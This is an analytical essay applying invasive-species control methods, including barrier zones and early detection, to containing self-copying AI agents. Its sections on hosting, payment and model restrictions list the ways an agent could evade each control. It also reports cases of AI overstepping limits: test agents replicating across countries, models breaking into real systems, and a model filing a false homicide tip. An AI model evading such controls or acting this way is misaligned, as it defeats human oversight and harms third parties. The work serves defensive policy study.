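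The moth advances when small colonies start ahead of the main population, grow and merge with it. Since 2000, the national Slow the Spread programme has maintained a barrier zone about 100 kilometres wide, where workers look for these colonies. Each year they set some 68,000 traps in and beside the zone, find about 730 new colonies and treat about 150, or only 0.8% of the land.

Most of the treatment consists of spreading artificial female scent from aircraft, so that males can't find mates. Lampert (2024), in *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species*, models the chance that a female mates as

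1 − e^(−*m*/(1 + 0.08*A*))

Here *m* is the average number of males that would find a female without treatment, and *A* is the spending in dollars per hectare. Spending $12.50 a hectare halves the number of males that find her. Her chance of mating then falls from 9.5% to 4.9% in a sparse colony where *m* is 0.1, but only from 99% to 92% in a dense one where *m* is 5. The treatment therefore suits new colonies, which also have a strong Allee effect with a threshold of about two to four egg masses per hectare.

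Between 2000 and 2020, the moth advanced by an average of 2.6 kilometres a year, compared with 19.6 historically, a difference of 340 kilometres over 20 years. The programme cost $238 million, or about $11 million a year. It probably didn't cause the whole reduction, because the historical figure averages estimates from different regions and habitats. The moth still advanced by 9.6 kilometres a year in the north, but retreated by 2.3 in the central region, where suitable trees are sparse.

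A barrier zone needs money every year. When budget cuts led managers to narrow the zone between 2007 and 2009, the moth began spreading faster in the parts they had dropped. In 2025, Minnesota cancelled its spring spraying for the first time in two decades because federal money hadn't arrived, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota cancels invasive moth treatment after federal funds cut* (2025). The US Forest Service's *Invasive species* page reports that the programme went on to complete its 2026 treatments in 11 states. Slowing other pests can cost more. Alberta spent about C$500 million on the mountain pine beetle between 2004 and 2017, according to *The value of looking ahead*.

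### What an agent depends on

Physical barriers can't contain software. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, an agent copied itself from Canada to three other countries in under three hours. Containment has to rely on restricting the services that agents use. The table gives rough judgements of who can restrict each service and how quickly.

| What the agent needs | Who can refuse it | How quickly | Main way round |
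|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | The company that runs the model | Within a day | A different company's model, or an open-weight model |
| A machine | The hosting company | Minutes, once it has identified the server | Another host, or a home computer |
| Money | Banks, card networks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Minutes for a card | Free services, stolen accounts, other cryptocurrencies |
| Add-ons | The marketplace that lists them | Minutes, once someone has reported them | Installing them from elsewhere |
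| Permission to operate | Employers and governments | Days for office computers, often years for a new law | Private devices and other countries |

### Model companies

On 3 April 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny announced that, from the next day, flat-rate Claude subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw and similar tools. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that a $20 monthly plan had let people run agents around the clock. Anthropic wanted to protect its computing capacity, and said in an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* that these tools put an "outsized strain" on its systems.

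Users could still connect OpenClaw to Claude by paying for what they used. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that some would pay up to 50 times as much. The analyst in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* faced costs of $25 to $50 a day and switched to the much cheaper Kimi.

The restriction lasted about ten weeks at most in its strict form. In May, Anthropic gave subscribers a new way to use their plans with outside agents, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*. In mid-June, Anthropic paused a further billing change. Use through outside tools then continued to count towards ordinary subscription limits, according to OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic*.

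Anthropic also struggled to say exactly what it prohibited. Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* recounts how the company banned using subscription logins in any other product, then said nothing had changed. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page bars outside developers from routing their users' requests through subscription logins. But OpenClaw can run Anthropic's own Claude Code program on the user's machine and pass work to it.

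Nobody has measured how many agents stopped because of the price rise. The number of exposed control panels fell between April and July, which is consistent with agents stopping but is weak evidence of it.

A company worried about safety could block particular behaviour instead of raising prices. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that model companies learn to recognise requests from self-copying agents and prepare to refuse them. An agent could respond by splitting a suspicious task into innocent-looking pieces or switching to another model.

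Blocks like these also catch people doing legitimate work. In November 2026, developers complained that Claude Code was refusing to help recreate existing games, even when a client had commissioned the work (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*). Some users of OpenAI's Codex lost their accounts for "cyber abuse", including one who was studying how Samsung televisions worked. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental". *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* reports that some researchers who check what data their devices send to manufacturers are now moving to open-weight models on their own machines.

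### How far do open-weight models weaken control?

Many people who use an open-weight model still depend on a company to run it for them. That company can refuse requests, as Anthropic can, although a customer it turns away may find the same model elsewhere. Users can avoid this dependence only by running the model on their own hardware, but the largest models are too big for most home computers, and smaller ones tend to be worse at running agents.

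Losing access to the best proprietary models therefore limits an agent only temporarily. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, an agent that had to switch to an open-weight model could handle tasks about a third as long. Six months later, it could do what the best proprietary models do today.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that removing Chinese open-weight models from American companies later would take years. Their examples of companies using these models include Airbnb and DoorDash, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

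The warning is a forecast by politicians who want to restrict these models. It is plausible for a large company that has built and tested its products around one model. An OpenClaw user can switch models in minutes, so the difficulty would be persuading them to do so. A rule about federal contracts would give a contractor a strong reason to switch but would not affect someone with a downloaded copy at home.

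### Hosting and payment

Hosting companies can switch off a server quickly once they know which one to target. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that they monitor servers that call language models often. Many ordinary web applications also do this, so monitoring would only produce a list of servers to examine. Hosts also earn money from agents. DigitalOcean, for example, has offered customers a ready-made OpenClaw server.

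Spending limits require less investigation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends caps on an agent's resources, spending and number of copies. If each agent needs a server that costs $5 a month, an account with a $50 monthly limit can support only ten agents. An agent could get around the cap by opening more accounts, and one person can already run many agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could trace the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each.

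Banks can block the card an agent uses within minutes. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, makes blocking more precise because it lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made the purchase. But it identifies only agents that use it. An agent that types its owner's card number into an ordinary website may look like the owner.

Cryptocurrency is harder to block. Exchanges can close accounts, and the companies behind some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, but many other tokens have no company that can do this. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that agents might move to new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. An agent may not need money at first, since several hosts offer small servers for free.

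### Add-on marketplaces

ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills, has had malicious listings since its early months. In February 2026, the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the 2,857 it examined. OpenClaw removed malicious listings and arranged for VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, to check new skills. In *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that researchers found more malicious skills in June, including two that stole data from Apple computers.

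The June discoveries don't show that the screening was useless, since it may well have stopped many others. But it has to adapt as attackers change their methods. Malicious instructions can hide in a skill's ordinary documentation, and Reid and colleagues cite a study in which such instructions regularly got past the defences of four agent frameworks. Reviewers may also have much more to read. The share of agent tools showing signs of AI authorship on one common type of server rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

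Removing a skill from a marketplace protects future users but doesn't delete it from agents that already have it. Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers cryptographically sign their tools so agents can check a tool's origin, and that registries be able to revoke bad tools quickly. Neither measure affects a skill that someone copies from a website or chat message. Marketplaces can therefore make agents safer, but they have little control over how many there are.

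### Workplaces and governments

An employer can remove OpenClaw from its own computers without asking anyone else. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* reports that Meta and other companies have banned it over fears about privacy and unpredictable behaviour. A ban protects the company's files as long as employees don't open them on their own devices. Some may do so if the agent saves them hours of work, so employees may be more likely to follow the ban if the company offers an approved alternative. Microsoft's OpenClaw-based assistant, Scout, has administrative controls for this purpose.

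Governments can also restrict what their own staff install. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. They didn't ban it nationwide. The warning may have kept agents away from bank records, but it doesn't seem to have slowed their spread elsewhere, since OpenClaw's web traffic from China rose steeply that month.

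### Who can order a recall?

If an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 of the European Union's AI Act lets national authorities order whoever is responsible for it to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that people already use.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless their use is prohibited or high-risk, or they are subject to the Act's transparency rules. Those rules cover systems that interact directly with people, which could include an OpenClaw agent that answers e-mail. A regulator could therefore argue that the exemption doesn't apply to such an agent.

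The regulator would still need someone to send the order to. The Act's main duties fall on those who supply AI systems in the course of business. Microsoft clearly does this with Scout. The OpenClaw foundation's position is less clear because it gives its code away, without a model. A hobbyist who posts a fork is an even weaker target for an order. People who use an agent purely for personal purposes have no duties under the Act as users.

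The European Commission can also ask the makers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall them, and can fine those that refuse. Such a request could close the official download page for an open-weight model but wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may fit the OpenClaw foundation better. It requires organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use to keep a security policy and cooperate with authorities. But most of the law's duties apply only from December 2027, and it exempts these organisations from fines.

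*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. These measures would affect an agent through its model. A framework contains no model, so its maker would probably have nothing to submit for approval.

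No authority can order every host, model company and marketplace to stop an agent at the same time. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and Reid and colleagues would like something similar for agents. They point out that nobody has brought the necessary companies together, and that a company might have no legal protection if it triggered a wide shutdown that interrupted innocent customers.

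### Does partial removal favour tougher agents?

Restrictions remove the agents that are easiest to reach. If agents copy themselves, copies of the survivors could make up most of the next population, as happens with bacteria that survive antibiotics.

Suppose there are 1,000 self-copying agents, and ten of them are hard to reach because they run open-weight models on machines that no hosting company controls. In each interval, both groups gain 20% and lose 10%, so they grow by 10%. A new restriction then raises losses to 40% for the ordinary agents but only to 12% for the hard-to-reach ones. The number of ordinary agents now falls by 20% per interval, while the number of hard-to-reach agents still grows by 8%.

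| Intervals | Ordinary agents, restricted | Hard-to-reach agents, restricted | All agents, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 11 | 47 | 6,700 |
| 40 | 0 | 217 | 45,000 |
| 60 | 0 | 1,013 | 304,000 |

After 60 intervals, the restricted population is back to its original size, and every agent in it is hard to reach. But without the restriction, the population would have been 300 times as large, and even the hard-to-reach agents would have been more numerous, at about 3,000.

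Competition could change this result. Suppose free servers and easily hacked machines can support only 1,000 agents, and hard-to-reach agents are slightly worse at getting access to them. Without a restriction, ordinary agents would take nearly all of this capacity and keep hard-to-reach agents rare. A restriction that removed the ordinary agents would free that capacity, and the population could return to 1,000, with nearly all of its members hard to reach. The restriction would then have reduced the number of agents only temporarily and left a population that is harder to remove.

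Agents might also adapt faster than bacteria because they can edit their own identity files. An agent that loses its account with one model company could add an instruction to use another company's model, and its copies would inherit that instruction. Such edits would help less if getting around a restriction required something scarce, such as a powerful computer.

Combining restrictions makes it harder for agents to adapt. If one agent in 100 can survive a block by model companies, one in 100 can survive a block by hosts, and the two abilities are independent, only one in 10,000 will survive both. In practice, the abilities often go together, since an agent running an open-weight model on a home computer escapes both blocks.

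The selection argument weighs against relying on a single weak restriction, but it is a poor reason to do nothing. Slow the Spread leaves hundreds of moth colonies untreated every year and has still slowed the moth's spread for two decades. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, higher losses also raise the critical population size, which could push a small population into decline. The case for holding back on restrictions is strongest when agents are already numerous, compete for the same machines and vary in how easy they are to remove. Nobody has confirmed such a population outside a laboratory.

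Agents that people install can undergo a similar shift without any copying. The analyst who moved to Kimi and the researchers who moved to local models became harder for American model companies to reach. They weren't dangerous, but once good tools exist for running agents beyond those companies' reach, people with worse intentions can use them too.

### The cost to legitimate users

Lampert's model calculates the speed of spread that minimises the combined cost of treatment and damage, and sometimes the best choice is to let a species advance slowly. Similarly, a restriction on agents isn't worthwhile if it does more harm to ordinary users than it prevents. On the low estimate of 640,000 running agents, a block that wrongly stopped 1% of them would cut off 6,400 agents from their owners.

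A price rise is especially poorly targeted. It affects people who pay their own bills, such as a parent whose agent watches for school e-mails, but when an agent runs on a stolen account, the account's owner pays.

Restrictions on copying would be better targeted. Most owners need only one or a few agents and seldom open a new hosting account. A growing population of self-copying agents constantly needs more machines, and often new accounts to rent them. Hosting companies could require a person to confirm each new account and start every customer with a low spending limit. The average owner would lose a few minutes, while the agents would have to find a willing or careless person for every new account. Proving that someone is a person is difficult at scale, as Reid and colleagues warn, and identity checks would take away some privacy. Hosts could limit the loss of privacy by checking only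 customers who want more than a few servers.

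## What would early detection and rapid response require?

Early detection and rapid response means searching for newcomers while they are few, with a removal plan ready. For agents, that would take routine searches of the internet, a reliable way to confirm the results, and an organisation with the money and authority to act within days. By late 2026 several groups were searching, but no organisation had the authority to coordinate a response.

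The strategy is best suited to agents that start other agents, because responders might stop a few hundred before they become a few million. It can't recall code that people have already copied.

### One fly in Auckland

In February 2015, a trap in an Auckland suburb caught a single male Queensland fruit fly, an Australian pest whose maggots ruin ripening fruit. New Zealand had no established population. Its response followed seven steps that are standard in this kind of work:

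1. Officials keep a watch list of species that are likely to arrive and do harm. This fly was an obvious candidate because it lives nearby, travels in fruit and attacks many crops.
2. They search for those species all the time. New Zealand had about 7,500 fruit fly traps, with scents that attract males.
3. A specialist identifies the find, since many flies look alike.
4. Searchers work outwards to learn how far the pest has spread, which biologists call delimitation. In Auckland, they set extra traps and checked fruit from gardens up to 1.5 kilometres away.
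5. Someone decides whether to attempt eradication, preferably by a rule that everyone accepted in advance.
6. Trained teams remove the pest, using money that is already available. In Auckland, they put out poisoned bait, collected fallen fruit and stopped residents from taking fresh fruit out of the area.
7. Searchers keep looking after the last find. They caught 14 adult flies in all, the last of them in March, and officials waited until December to declare the fly eradicated.

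A decision rule can use several criteria instead of a single number. During New Zealand's successful campaign against the great white butterfly, which threatened the country's native cresses, advisers repeatedly rated nine criteria as not met, marginally met or substantially met. One criterion was whether searchers could still find the butterfly when it was rare. The advisers grew more optimistic even as the known infested area expanded, because they were learning that they could find and kill the insect.

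### How much searching is worth paying for?

Fruit flies have the best eradication record of any large group of pests. *Eradication of tephritid fruit fly pest populations* (Suckling, Kean and colleagues, 2016) covers 211 programmes against 17 species in 31 countries, of which about 7% failed. None of the 85 programmes against the Mediterranean fruit fly failed, compared with 12% of the 108 against the group that includes the Queensland fruit fly. Programmes cost between $0.1 million and $240 million each, depending on the area infested, and averaged about $12 million in 2012 dollars.

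These results somewhat overstate the success of eradication, because authorities never started some planned programmes against long-established flies and changed others to suppression before they began. The entomologist James Carey has long argued that California's repeated Mediterranean fruit fly outbreaks come from a population that was never fully removed. If he is right, some of the recorded successes only suppressed the flies for a time.

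Suckling and colleagues conclude that surveillance pays for itself because small infestations are easier to eradicate. Economists look for the amount of surveillance that minimises the combined cost of searching, removal and damage, since extra searching can cost more than it saves.

Suppose a pest reaches a region once every four years on average. Each time the number of traps doubles, the area infested by the time someone notices halves, and so does the cost of removal. The table shows the result in millions of dollars, excluding crop damage. The figures are invented, except for the $12 million average for a response, which one row uses.

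| Traps | Trapping, per year | One response | Responses, per year | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 24 | 6.00 | 6.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 12 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 4,000 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 8,000 | 2.00 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 16,000 | 4.00 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 4.38 |

If the region spends *S* million dollars a year on trapping and *K*/*S* million on responses, the total is lowest when *S* = √*K*. With *K* at 1.5, the best trapping budget is about $1.2 million, enough for 4,900 traps. If the pest arrived four times as often, the best number of traps would only double.

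Where the traps go also matters. The American *National Early Detection and Rapid Response (EDRR) Framework* supports pilot projects that search invasion hotspots. It also includes a plan for emergency money for surveillance in national parks after unexpected ground disturbance, which can let weeds establish themselves. For agents, the equivalent disturbance is the release of a much better model, so the weeks after a release would be a sensible time to search harder.

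The same reasoning shows when to stop looking. Suppose two surveys have found nothing, but there is still a 14% chance that survivors remain. A third survey costs $500,000 and has a 60% chance of finding any survivors, which would avoid a second $12 million response. The survey is worth about $1 million on average, more than it costs, so it should go ahead. If it also finds nothing, the chance that survivors remain drops to 6%, and a fourth survey would be worth only about $430,000, less than it costs.

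### How long do responders have?

Detection helps only if responders can act before the population outgrows them. Let *T* be the time the population takes to double, *N* the number of agents when someone detects them, and *C* the largest number that responders could clear. After *t* days there are *N* × 2^(*t*/*T*) agents. Setting this equal to *C* and solving for *t* gives

response window = *T* × log₂(*C*/*N*)

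Suppose the agents double every three days, someone detects them when there are 1,000, and responders could remove up to 30,000. The population would reach that limit after growing 30-fold, which takes 4.9 doublings, or about 15 days. The table shows how this time changes if one of the three numbers changes.

| Change | Response window |
|---|---|
| None | 14.7 days |
| Detection at 500 agents | 17.7 days |
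| Capacity for 60,000 agents | 17.7 days |
| Detection at 100 agents | 24.7 days |
| Capacity for 300,000 agents | 24.7 days |
| Doubling time of 5 days | 24.5 days |
| Doubling time of 6 days | 29.4 days |

Detecting the agents when there are half as many gives responders one more doubling time, or three days. Doubling the capacity to remove them gives the same extra time. Earlier detection is usually better, because it also leaves fewer agents to remove and less damage to repair.

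Lengthening the agents' doubling time from three days to five would give responders about as much extra time as detecting the agents when there are a tenth as many. Low default spending limits and a human check on each new hosting account might slow their growth this much, and both would take effect before anyone had detected the agents.

Slower growth also makes each removal team more effective. A population that doubles every three days grows by about 23% per day, so responders would have to remove nearly 7,000 agents a day to hold a population of 30,000 steady. If the doubling time were six days, the same number of daily removals would hold 60,000 steady, and the window would be about 35 days instead of 29.

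Responders have to finish every step within the window. If they need two days to confirm the detection, five to trace the other agents and four to get permission from a court or a minister, a 15-day window leaves four days for removal. Getting permission in advance would double that to eight days without any improvement in technology.

A window of days might also be optimistic. In the laboratory demonstration by Air and colleagues, an agent made a chain of three copies in under three hours. If every copy kept making others at that pace, the 15-day window would shrink to about four and a half hours. Growth on the open internet would probably be much slower, but if it came close to that speed, the response would have to start automatically.

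### What exists for agents?

A watch list for agents would list behaviours rather than product names, since anyone can rename a framework. It might include opening new hosting accounts without a person's approval, copying the agent's identity files to machines its owner doesn't control, and using stolen passwords to pay for a model.

Some model companies have moved away from treating self-replication as a formal warning sign. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication among the thresholds that required stronger safeguards for a model. The company reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. These changes came as newer models were getting much better at replication tests.

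Internet scanning is further along. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that looks for security problems and reports them to network owners for free, has begun scanning daily for 15 hacking frameworks. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) explains that these frameworks let language models find and exploit weak systems with little human involvement. The scans found about 4,200 exposed copies worldwide, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*. Censys scans for 44 AI products of all kinds, and the number of exposed systems it found rose from about 164,000 to nearly 268,000 in nine months, as Sabin reports.

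These scans show where software is visible, but not whether it is copying itself or who is using it. Some of the 4,200 hacking tools probably belong to security teams testing their employers' networks.

Decoy servers, which security researchers call honeypots, look like poorly protected machines and record whatever tries to break in. Most break-in attempts come from simple scripts, so to pick out AI agents, a decoy can include a hidden instruction that only a language model would follow. It can then measure how quickly the reply comes, because a person would take longer than a model.

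Palisade Research, the group behind the replication tests, set up decoys of this kind in October 2024. By April 2025 it had recorded more than 11 million attempts to break into them. Eight appeared to come from AI agents, and Palisade confirmed two. Agents have improved greatly since then, so their share of attempts is probably higher now. Shadowserver also uses decoys, but its results aren't directly comparable with Palisade's.

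The name a website visitor gives is poor evidence of its identity. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* describes automated scanners that use the names of AI companies' web crawlers while looking for files that often contain passwords. A responder who trusted those names would contact the wrong company and miss the real operator.

Registries hold a different kind of evidence. ClawHub can track who uploads a skill and how many agents install it, and model hosting sites can track downloads. In some of the replication tests, agents downloaded the new copy's parameters from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, instead of transferring them from the previous machine, though nobody had told them to. A sudden series of such downloads to newly rented servers could be an early sign of self-copying agents, although many businesses set up new servers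 the same way.

Model companies have the most detailed view of agents that use their models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that runs during the company's own tests. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It detects and responds in one step, as a very fast outbreak would require. But the classifier covers Anthropic's tests, not the millions of agents that customers run.

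Reviewing old records is much slower. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. By September, the company had disclosed four break-ins into real systems.

### A tip that nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after it was submitted. Anthropic itself didn't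 know about it for more than two months, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the tip did little harm. But the spam filter didn't identify the sender as an AI model or warn anyone who could have stopped it. The company that had records of the model's actions took over two months to find the relevant one.

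An outbreak might be noticed in less than 81 days, because a growing population of agents would leave traces on many machines and so be harder to miss than a single web form. Even so, 81 days would be far too long, because a population that doubled every three days could double 27 times in that period. The tip in this case came from a known company's own model, whereas a self-copying agent might have no owner to report it.

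Reports from outsiders could speed up detection. Tobin and colleagues found that, for insects without a good trap, eradication programmes that used sightings from the public succeeded more often than those that didn't. People who run websites, pay hosting bills or own an agent will sometimes notice odd behaviour before any scanner detects it, so they need one obvious place to report it.

Governments and companies have so far promised only to consider a shared system. The Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that leaders signed on 9 November 2026, describes rapid alert systems as essential but commits signatories only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories also recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of classifying them in the same way.

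The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies a day after the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, did. An alert system that included them would reach the main places where people get the models and frameworks used to build agents.

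The developers also promised to build ways of shutting down model operations "within their control". That wouldn't cover an agent running a downloaded model, although the declaration acknowledges the risk of people removing the safeguards from such models.

### Compared with prevention and suppression

Before anyone publishes a framework, its maker holds every copy and can decide not to release it. No later measure is as easy or as complete. But this works only if everyone who could publish something similar also holds back. If 20 groups could each release a dangerous framework, and each independently has a 95% chance of deciding against it, there is only a 36% chance that none of them will release one. Twenty is a plausible number, given that four offshoots and rivals of OpenClaw appeared within two weeks in February 2026.

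Prevention is more promising for the most capable models, because few companies can make them. A company that keeps a model's parameters private can still block misuse after release. Frameworks, which a hobbyist can write in a weekend, need early response as well as prevention. If prevention stopped 70% of dangerous releases and early response stopped 60% of the rest, 12% would get past both.

If early response fails, the remaining option is suppression, which can become expensive because it never ends. Slow the Spread, which holds back the spongy moth, costs about $11 million a year, nearly as much as the average fruit fly eradication. If those prices applied to the same pest, eradication would be cheaper as long as the pest stayed away for more than about 13 months.

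Agents might return sooner than that because their code would still be available, so an early response would have to be easy enough to repeat. Much of the work would go into setting up the searches and agreements, which would still be in place for the next outbreak.

### False alarms and harmless newcomers

Most new programs, like most plants introduced to a new region, never cause serious harm. Trying to remove every new framework would do far more damage than the frameworks would. Early response makes sense only if monitoring costs little and removal is rare. If removing a population of agents would cost $1 million, including the cost to innocent users, and the harm the agents might do would cost $100 million, removal is worthwhile once the chance of that harm passes 1%. A framework should never be removed just because it is new. For example, Alice's agent BobClaw copied itself to a rented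 server because she told it to, and nobody had any reason to interfere.

Even a good test for agents that copy themselves without permission would produce many false alarms, as would a test for disguised rewrites of a framework. Suppose 640,000 agents are running, which is the low estimate, and 100 of them are copying themselves without permission. A test that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 dangerous agents and about 6,400 harmless ones, and developers would have to spend much of their time appealing against the mistakes.

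This is why investigators should identify dangerous agents before removing any. If they applied a second, independent check with the same accuracy to everything the first had flagged, 81 dangerous agents and 64 harmless ones would still be flagged. They could then pause the servers without deleting anything and let owners appeal, so the owner of a wrongly flagged agent would lose a few hours instead of the agent's whole memory.

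With the second check, though, 19 of the 100 dangerous agents would escape. If those 19 doubled every three days, there would be 100 again in about a week. Responders would have to keep searching, and in a very fast outbreak they might have to act on the first test alone.

The checks apply to what running agents do, so developers can still publish code without asking permission. Hosting and model companies do most of the work. A developer whose framework is unusually good at spawning new agents might still get more questions, which is a burden for an unpaid maintainer. Funding for the response should pay for someone to help answer them.

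### Searching without reading everyone's email

An agent's messages can include its owner's medical results, passwords and family arguments. Letting officials read them to find a few rogue agents would be a serious intrusion, and it would probably push users to run models on their own machines, where nobody else could read the messages.

Much of the useful evidence is less private. A scan collects only what a server already shows to any visitor. A decoy records only those who try to get into it. Hosting companies can count how quickly an account rents new servers without opening any files on them. Protecting privacy is harder for model companies, because requests to copy an agent are mixed in with ordinary requests. They can limit the intrusion by having software do the first check, keeping only the flagged records, and passing on warnings without the conversations.

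Under these limits, an agent using an open-weight model on a home computer could escape all these searches until it attacked another machine or hit a decoy. This is a reason to invest in decoys and to accept that responders will sometimes start late, because the alternative is to search private homes.

### Who would be in charge?

When the Auckland trap caught its fly, it was already clear which ministry was responsible, and New Zealand's biosecurity law had already given officials the power to restrict the movement of fruit and enter gardens. If a scanner found 1,000 self-copying agents in December 2026, its operators could warn network owners and national cybersecurity teams, but they couldn't make a hosting company in another country switch off a server.

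Countries can be good at one kind of response and poor at another. *Capacity of countries to reduce biological invasions* (Latombe, Seebens and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the ability to prevent or contain new arrivals early from the expertise, resources and willingness to reduce damage from established species. It also cites research linking weak governance and corruption to higher exports of foreign species, because such countries police outgoing goods poorly. Agents could exploit similarly weak enforcement by renting servers from hosts that ignore complaints.

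The most serious objection to relying on early response today is that no one is in charge of it, but governments could fix much of this without a new international body. Each country could name its cybersecurity agency as the lead for self-copying agents. The agency would receive reports, confirm them and send a standard alert to the companies that host agents, run models and process payments. Those companies would agree beforehand to pause the accounts named in an alert within hours of receiving it, and the law would protect them if they acted in good faith.

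The agency would also need money before an outbreak. The United States has a Rapid Response Fund for Aquatic Invasive Species, so responders don't have to wait for a new budget while mussels spread through a lake. A similar fund for AI agents could pay for investigators and compensate people whose servers were shut down by mistake.

The agency could test these measures by starting a few harmless agents on rented servers, without warning the companies, and having them imitate a growing population by renting more machines each day. The number running when the first company noticed would be *N* in the formula, and the number the companies could pause in a day would help estimate *C*.
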